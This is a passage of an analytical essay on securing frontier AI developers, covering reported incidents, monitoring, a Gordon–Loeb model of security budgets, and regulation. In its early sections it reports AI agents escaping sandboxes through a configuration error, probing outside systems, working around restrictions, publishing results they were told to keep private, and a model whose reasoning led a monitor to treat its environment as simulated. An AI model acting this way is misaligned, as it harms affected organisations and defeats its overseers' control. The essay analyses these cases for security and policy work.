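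OpenAI had to pause training again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The configuration error is the more likely cause of the pause, although The Intelligencer's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) linked the decision to a disclosure, hours earlier, about agents' conduct on government websites over the summer. The pause began around September 20, several days before that disclosure.

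Much of what the companies did during and around these pauses was ordinary cybersecurity practice. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and reduced standing privileges (permissions that stay active when nobody needs them). Anthropic had already cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

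The newer measure is automated monitoring of the models' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. It believes its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, though that may be optimistic, since OpenAI knew by then what to look for. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

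People may also be too slow to respond. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. If the alert is of the most severe kind, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour would have been fast enough in July if the monitors had given a day's warning, but it would be too slow for agents that set one another six-minute deadlines. OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases.

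### Whether better configuration would have been enough

The case for the standard view is strong. Anthropic's incidents depended on an open internet connection, OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs weeks in advance, and the September escape began with a configuration error. OpenAI writes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever. Security researchers already run hostile software in sealed environments to study it. A competent CISO could run a hacking test the same way, assuming from the start that the agent will try to get out.

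But competent, well-funded teams had trouble doing this. In the months before the July disclosures, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had prioritised hardening its defences over other work where necessary. It still overlooked its tests, especially those that partners ran. OpenAI's September error came after two months of repairs. When OpenAI then had its own agents attack the new defences, they found more misconfigurations and previously unknown flaws, and some of the agents reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and says that no remaining route was both easy to exploit and hidden from its monitors.

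Misconfigurations are failures of execution, however often they recur. Unknown flaws are a more serious problem, because an agent that can find them may be able to do much more than its permissions allow. Even so, the standard answer is to add independent layers of defense, as a company would against a skilled human intruder.

Ordinary security lacks a control over an agent's inclination to break the rules. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the Hugging Face breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. During training, OpenAI's research model had sometimes earned rewards for probing its surroundings, and did so more often as training continued. A firewall can block such behaviour but can't remove the model's tendency towards it. Anthropic's pre-release tests were meant to find dangerous tendencies, but they didn't reveal that misbehaviour this severe was possible.

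These were hacking tests with the safeguards off, so the risk may be lower in ordinary use. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. But agents have also ignored limits outside hacking tests. In July, OpenAI described an internal model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. One example came from a test of training a small language model efficiently. Transformer reports that the model also published benchmark results that OpenAI had told it to keep private. The company withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and began using it internally again.

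It is also hard to tell how common such behaviour is. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in August that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This makes it less likely that the behaviour was an isolated accident, but the number includes incidents of unknown severity and comes from a single company.

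Sealed hacking tests differ from ordinary security only in degree, because the usual method leads to the right safeguards. Agents that do everyday work inside a frontier developer are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* prescribes sandboxes for models in research, but behavioural tests and close monitoring for models that staff use internally. A developer can't fully seal off an agent that has to work on its code and experiments, so security depends more on predicting how the agent will behave. Neither company can yet do that reliably, so the CISO has no sound way to estimate how likely an agent is to misuse its access. That is probably a difference in kind, although there is no publicly known case of a developer's agent stealing its weights.

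The pump company may buy the same model to order its parts. Its CISO can't predict the model's behaviour any better, but she can avoid most of the problem by giving it no tasks riskier than that.

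## Setting the budget and deciding who may accept the remaining risk

The pump company's CISO bought only safeguards that prevented more loss than they cost. The board set her budget, and a director accepted the remaining risk. At a frontier developer, both decisions affect many people outside the company. An economic model of security spending can show how much counting those people's losses would change the budget, but not who has the right to accept a risk on their behalf.

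### The Gordon–Loeb model

The usual starting point is a model by two economists at the University of Maryland. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more, *L* the loss, and *z* the extra spending. The spending lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), so the company's net gain is:

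[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The first part is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and the company should choose the *z* that maximizes the whole expression. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar prevents less expected loss than the one before, so the company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of it.

For two broad families of *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37 per cent (1/*e*) of *v* × *L*, the expected loss without new spending. The best amount is often much lower. The pump company's CISO spent $60,000 against an expected loss of $200,000, or 30 per cent.

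To apply the model to a frontier developer, using invented numbers, suppose that *S* = *v*/(10*z* + 1), with money in billions of dollars. Assume also that someone is certain to try to steal the weights this year, that the attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success without new spending, and that a theft would cost the developer $10 billion.

The last dollar prevents one dollar of loss when 10*vL*/(10*z* + 1)² = 1, so the best *z* is (√(10*vL*) − 1)/10. Here *vL* is 2, which gives a budget of about $350 million. Spending that much lowers the chance of theft to 4.5 per cent.

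Now suppose the theft would also cost outsiders $90 billion. With a total loss of $100 billion, the same formula gives a budget of about $1.3 billion and a 1.4 per cent chance of theft. The table shows the developer's costs and everyone's costs at several levels of spending.

| Spending | Chance of theft | Spending plus developer's expected loss | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
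| Nothing | 20% | $2.00 billion | $20.00 billion |
| $100 million | 10% | $1.10 billion | $10.10 billion |
| $347 million (best for the developer) | 4.5% | $0.79 billion | $4.82 billion |
| $1.31 billion (best for everyone) | 1.4% | $1.46 billion | $2.73 billion |
| $3 billion | 0.6% | $3.06 billion | $3.65 billion |

Moving from the smaller budget to the larger one costs the developer about $970 million and reduces its own expected loss by only about $310 million, leaving it about $660 million worse off. Outsiders gain about $2.75 billion, so the larger budget is clearly better overall, but it would put the developer at a disadvantage against a rival that kept to the smaller one.

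The same mathematics works for either budget, but what the company counts as the loss, *L*, differs. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later guide to the model, equates the loss with the value of the information, which suits the pump company's drawings but leaves out losses to people who never owned the information. Researchers have since extended the model to include losses to society. In one extension, as Kanai and Matsuura (2026) describe it in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System*, companies invest less than is socially desirable because the benefits of security are hard to see as profit.

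Outsiders could suffer losses from something less extreme than a biological weapon. According to the Financial Times report that Gupta summarises, US officials have disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards, which protect financial systems and national security information. If a thief got a model with that ability, much of the damage would fall on banks, their customers and governments.

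### Where the model gives bad advice

Gordon and Loeb proved the 37 per cent limit only for their two families of *S* and left open whether it held more widely. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it doesn't, by constructing a case within their assumptions in which the best spending approaches half the expected loss. He also found cases in which it approaches the whole expected loss, but these required relaxing a technical condition on how smooth *S* has to be.

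An extreme case shows why. If every dollar prevents slightly more than a dollar of loss, the company should keep paying until the threat is gone. Willemson also points out that there is no reason to assume either of the original families matches a real defence. A finance director who cites the 37 per cent rule to reject a security budget is therefore relying on a formula that nobody has shown to fit the company.

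Another result is more worrying for a company that faces states. In one of the two families, very exposed information is so expensive to protect that the company should spend nothing on protecting it. In Gordon and Loeb's example, a company with a potential loss of $400,000 does best to spend nothing if the chance of a successful attack is above about 70 per cent. If the loss were ten times as large, that limit would rise to about 97 per cent. A developer that counted only its own loss might thus conclude that a state would succeed anyway and spend nothing on stopping it, even though the harm to outsiders would justify a serious defence.

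Gordon and Loeb acknowledge other limits of their model. They assume that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. They consider this unrealistic for a catastrophe, because most people would rather pay the certain amount. They also write that the model is not intended for national or public assets, or for losses that could be catastrophic. Model weights are private property, but if their theft could cause a disaster, they fall under the exclusion for catastrophic losses.

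The model also treats the chance of an attack as fixed. An extension by Matsuura lets spending reduce that chance as well, because attackers may avoid a well-defended company. This deterrence probably helps the pump company, since a criminal can attack another factory instead, but a state that wants one of the few frontier models has far fewer alternatives.

### Defences that work only when complete

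Gordon and Loeb's smooth curve would be especially misleading if defences against a state achieve little until nearly all of them are in place. An attacker with enough time and money can look for whatever gap remains. A shielded building doesn't help much if the attacker can get the weights through a supplier's software.

Suppose a full set of defences costs $2 billion. The first $1.9 billion lowers the chance of theft from 20 to 19 per cent, and the final $100 million lowers it to 2 per cent. The total loss from a theft is again $100 billion.

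A CISO who decides on security spending in steps of $100 million would reject the first step, because it would prevent only about $50 million in expected loss. The next 18 steps would look equally bad, so she would never reach the last one, which prevents $17 billion. The whole package prevents $18 billion in expected loss for $2 billion, so she should buy all 20 steps together.

If she counts only the developer's own loss of $10 billion, the package prevents $1.8 billion in losses and still isn't worth $2 billion. Looking at the whole package solves the problem of small steps but doesn't make the company count the harm to outsiders.

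Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that security spending often comes in lumps. They defend the smooth curve partly by arguing that a company can divide many purchases into smaller payments and reverse others, for example by selling equipment. This is reasonable for software and monitoring staff but less convincing for the secure rooms and custom chips in the SL5 draft, which take years to prepare and would be hard to resell.

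A competent CISO can compare complete packages, so the threshold alone doesn't make her job different in kind. But she doesn't know where the threshold is, which is a harder problem. If she stops at $1.5 billion because she wrongly thinks the defences are complete, she has wasted most of the money. Real defences are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold, since partial improvements can still stop weaker states and criminals. But the whole calculation depends on how protection against top-priority state operations changes with spending, which nobody has measured.

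The estimated cost of SL5 is also very rough. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but stressed that the estimate was not well calibrated. He runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and used to work on Anthropic's security team.

If he is right, a company with a budget of $30 billion a year would have to spend $10 billion on security. Where the 37 per cent rule holds, spending that much would make sense only if the expected loss was at least $27 billion. If the chance of theft was 20 per cent, a single theft would have to cost about $136 billion, more than 13 times what the invented developer would lose. Jeffrey thinks commercial incentives may be enough to get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5.

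Official security grades also create thresholds. Kanai and Matsuura studied a scheme that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry is setting up to rate companies' security from three to five stars. For three stars, a security expert must confirm the company's self-declaration. Four stars require certification by an outside body, and five are for areas such as defence and critical infrastructure. In Kanai and Matsuura's model, companies seek three stars to avoid losing customers and four to win new ones.

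Kanai and Matsuura's simulations suggest that generous support for the lowest rating can discourage companies from going further. For example, three stars might bring a company $4 million in business at a cost of $2 million, and four stars $8 million at a cost of $5 million. The company would choose four stars and gain $3 million. If the government offers $1.5 million to companies that stop at three stars, the company would gain $3.5 million by stopping there. Kanai and Matsuura call this the "checkbox compliance trap". A government that rewarded AI developers for reaching SL3 could make the same mistake, because customers may see little reason to pay more for a supplier at SL4 or SL5.

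### Who may accept the remaining risk

Even with the best budget, $1.3 billion, the hypothetical developer has a 1.4 per cent chance of losing its weights, and outsiders face an expected loss of almost $1.3 billion. With the smaller budget, outsiders' expected loss is $4 billion, nine times the developer's.

The pump company's board can accept the remaining risk because the owners appointed it and will bear most of the loss. The AI developer's board has the same authority over its owners' money, but it has none from the people who would lose the other $90 billion. Shareholders can sell their shares and customers can leave, while someone harmed by a criminal using the stolen model may never have heard of the developer.

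Liability is one possible answer. If the developer had to compensate everyone a stolen model harmed, its own loss would become $100 billion and it would have a reason to choose the larger budget. But a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. A developer worth $30 billion would treat a $100 billion disaster as a $30 billion one. The victims would also have to show that the stolen model contributed to the harm, which would be difficult if nobody knew about the theft.

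Defenders of company discretion can point out that outsiders benefit from AI too. If strict security delays a medical discovery by a year, patients bear part of the harm, and the developer leaves that harm out of its accounts, as it does the harm from theft. A complete calculation would include both. This is a good argument against demanding the strongest possible security regardless of the consequences, but it doesn't give the developer a special right to decide how much risk strangers should take in return for those benefits.

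Elected governments have a better claim to make that decision, because they already weigh public benefits against public dangers in other industries. Their claim is incomplete, since a stolen model could harm people in countries that had no say in the rules. But a government can require the company to explain the risk and can reject the explanation.

Both steps meet the test for a difference in kind from ordinary corporate security if the harm to outsiders is large. The usual method would give the wrong budget even if the CISO carried it out perfectly, and the person who signs off on the remaining risk couldn't properly accept all of it. If the harm to outsiders is small compared with the developer's own loss, the usual method gives roughly the right budget and the difference is one of degree.

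### How other industries handle the problem

Advocates of the standard view can reply that companies in several industries already have to follow security rules set by others, as the invented pump company with a chlorine tank would. Mitch and colleagues compared American security regimes for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electric grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors, and concluded that regulators and industry groups created most of them because they thought the market was not producing enough security.

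These rules exist for different reasons. The chemical and nuclear rules are meant to prevent disasters that would harm the public more than the company. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. The electric grid and card payments have rules because one careless company could cause trouble for all the others. Contractors have to protect classified information as a condition of working for the government.

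All these regimes change the company's calculation, either by penalising weak security or by rewarding good security, for example with a government contract. A rule can also deal with thresholds by requiring a complete set of defences, so the company never has to justify each piece separately.

Some regimes have worked badly:

- The electric grid relied on voluntary standards for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress made standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.
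- Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators for health-data rules fell by 30 per cent, and at one point only 60 were left, while complaints and incidents rose substantially.
- The programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies became so slow that some agencies used unapproved services.
- Some scanners for checking compliance with payment-card rules missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates.
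- The chemical-security programme went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance. Its legal authority expired in 2023, and the government can no longer enforce it.

Mitch and colleagues infer that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, reliable checks and a means of enforcement. They couldn't establish which regimes produce the best security, because too little information about companies' actual performance is public. These industries therefore provide little evidence about how well imposed standards keep attackers out.

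The nuclear industry also offers a way to divide responsibility. American regulators tell nuclear operators which kinds of attackers they must be able to stop. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, exempts them from designing their plants to withstand an attack by a foreign government, because national defence is the government's job. A frontier developer could similarly be responsible for defending against criminals, insiders and ordinary state operations, while the government took responsibility for defending against the operations that foreign states give top priority.

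### What current rules require

Current rules for frontier developers leave most of the decision with the company. The table compares a company policy, a European code and two American state laws.

| Rule | What it requires for security | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic publishes plans for its safeguards and reports on the remaining risks | Anthropic; its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review |
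| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Companies that sign name the attackers they aim to stop, including outsiders and insiders, and adopt suitable safeguards | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers publish and follow a framework that covers the protection of unreleased weights | The state attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
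| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Large developers publish their safety practices and report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

None of the four sets a minimum such as SL3 or SL4. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own safeguards, and the attorney general can act if it doesn't follow them. This gives the developer a reason to keep its promises, but also to promise less. The EU code is more specific. A developer that signs it has to state which attackers it is defending against, and can hardly claim not to expect attacks by states, but it still decides how well its defences have to work.

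Signing the code is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. A company that doesn't sign has to show this some other way.

The rules also differ on when a company has to report a theft. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service had quietly copied its weights might have nothing to report under that definition. The EU code treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself and calls for a first report within five days. The European rule is much more useful for estimating how often such thefts happen.

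In the invented case, the larger security budget costs the developer $660 million more than it gets back, so a $1 million fine would barely affect its decision. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or $900 million for a company with sales of $30 billion. That could change the decision, but only if the company thought the Commission was likely to find the weakness and impose a fine close to the maximum.

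Anthropic's policy depends on the company's willingness to keep it. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a pause by one developer might put a less careful rival in front. But the change also shows why a company's own commitment can't settle what risk the public should bear, since the company can revise the limit when keeping it becomes expensive.

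### Mandates, government help and the objections to both

Several people who have worked on national security want the government to do more. Anne Neuberger, for example, has called for mandatory improvements. According to Gupta, Brianna Rosen says companies also need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the government. The two requests make sense together, because a developer can't prepare for attacks that only an intelligence service knows about.

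Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to organise this. The strictest would be a law covering all developers of high-risk models, with inspections and government specialists who try to break in. A new institute in the US Department of Commerce would run the scheme and could suspend a company's operations. They think this option has the best chance of producing defences against states, but it would impose the largest costs.

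The government could instead set security conditions for developers that want to sell to federal agencies. This would burden the industry less, though a developer could avoid the rules by giving up those sales. Developers could also run their own certification scheme, which would probably be practical but lenient. Or the government could offer intelligence, testing and staff vetting without requiring anything in return. That would help companies that already want better security but have little effect on the rest.

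The most common objection to strict rules is their cost. Such rules could favour the largest developers because a small company may not be able to afford an inspection team, let alone a shielded building. Regulators can reduce this problem by matching the rules to how dangerous a model is, but they can't eliminate it, since a small company with a very dangerous model would need the same protection as a large one.

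*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically analyzes a market in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because its customers get part of the benefit. A minimum standard raises investment, but a strict one reduces profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. The analysis covers everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Its result is therefore only suggestive for weight theft, where losing a supplier that can't protect a dangerous model might be better than keeping it.

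Critics also worry that American companies could lose their lead, because strong isolation slows research and developers in China may not face similar rules. The most advanced models available to the public could then be less secure. However, weak security can also lose a developer its lead, because a rival that obtains its stolen weights has the finished model. It isn't known how much the rules would slow research or how likely a theft is without them, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

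Government involvement doesn't guarantee good security either. Jeffrey gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion. The American government had strong reasons to protect it, but Chinese hackers got many of the plans, partly by attacking less secure companies in the supply chain. Chinese hackers also stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, which held private information that applicants for security clearances have to disclose. If the government vetted AI developers' staff, it would have to protect those files too.

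The objection about state control would apply even if the government were very good at security. Officials who decide which engineers may work on a model, and who have staff inside its data centres, could influence what the company builds. They might also want the model for surveillance or military use. Some of this is avoidable, since an inspector can test whether the weights are secure without having a copy of them, and chemical plants remained privately owned under federal security rules.

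If the government took responsibility for defending AI developers against top-priority state attacks, as it does for nuclear plants, it would be harder to keep at a distance. An air force can defend a power station from outside the fence, but government specialists would probably need to work inside the developer's network to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying weights. The company would then have to trust them with some of the access it is trying to deny to everyone else.
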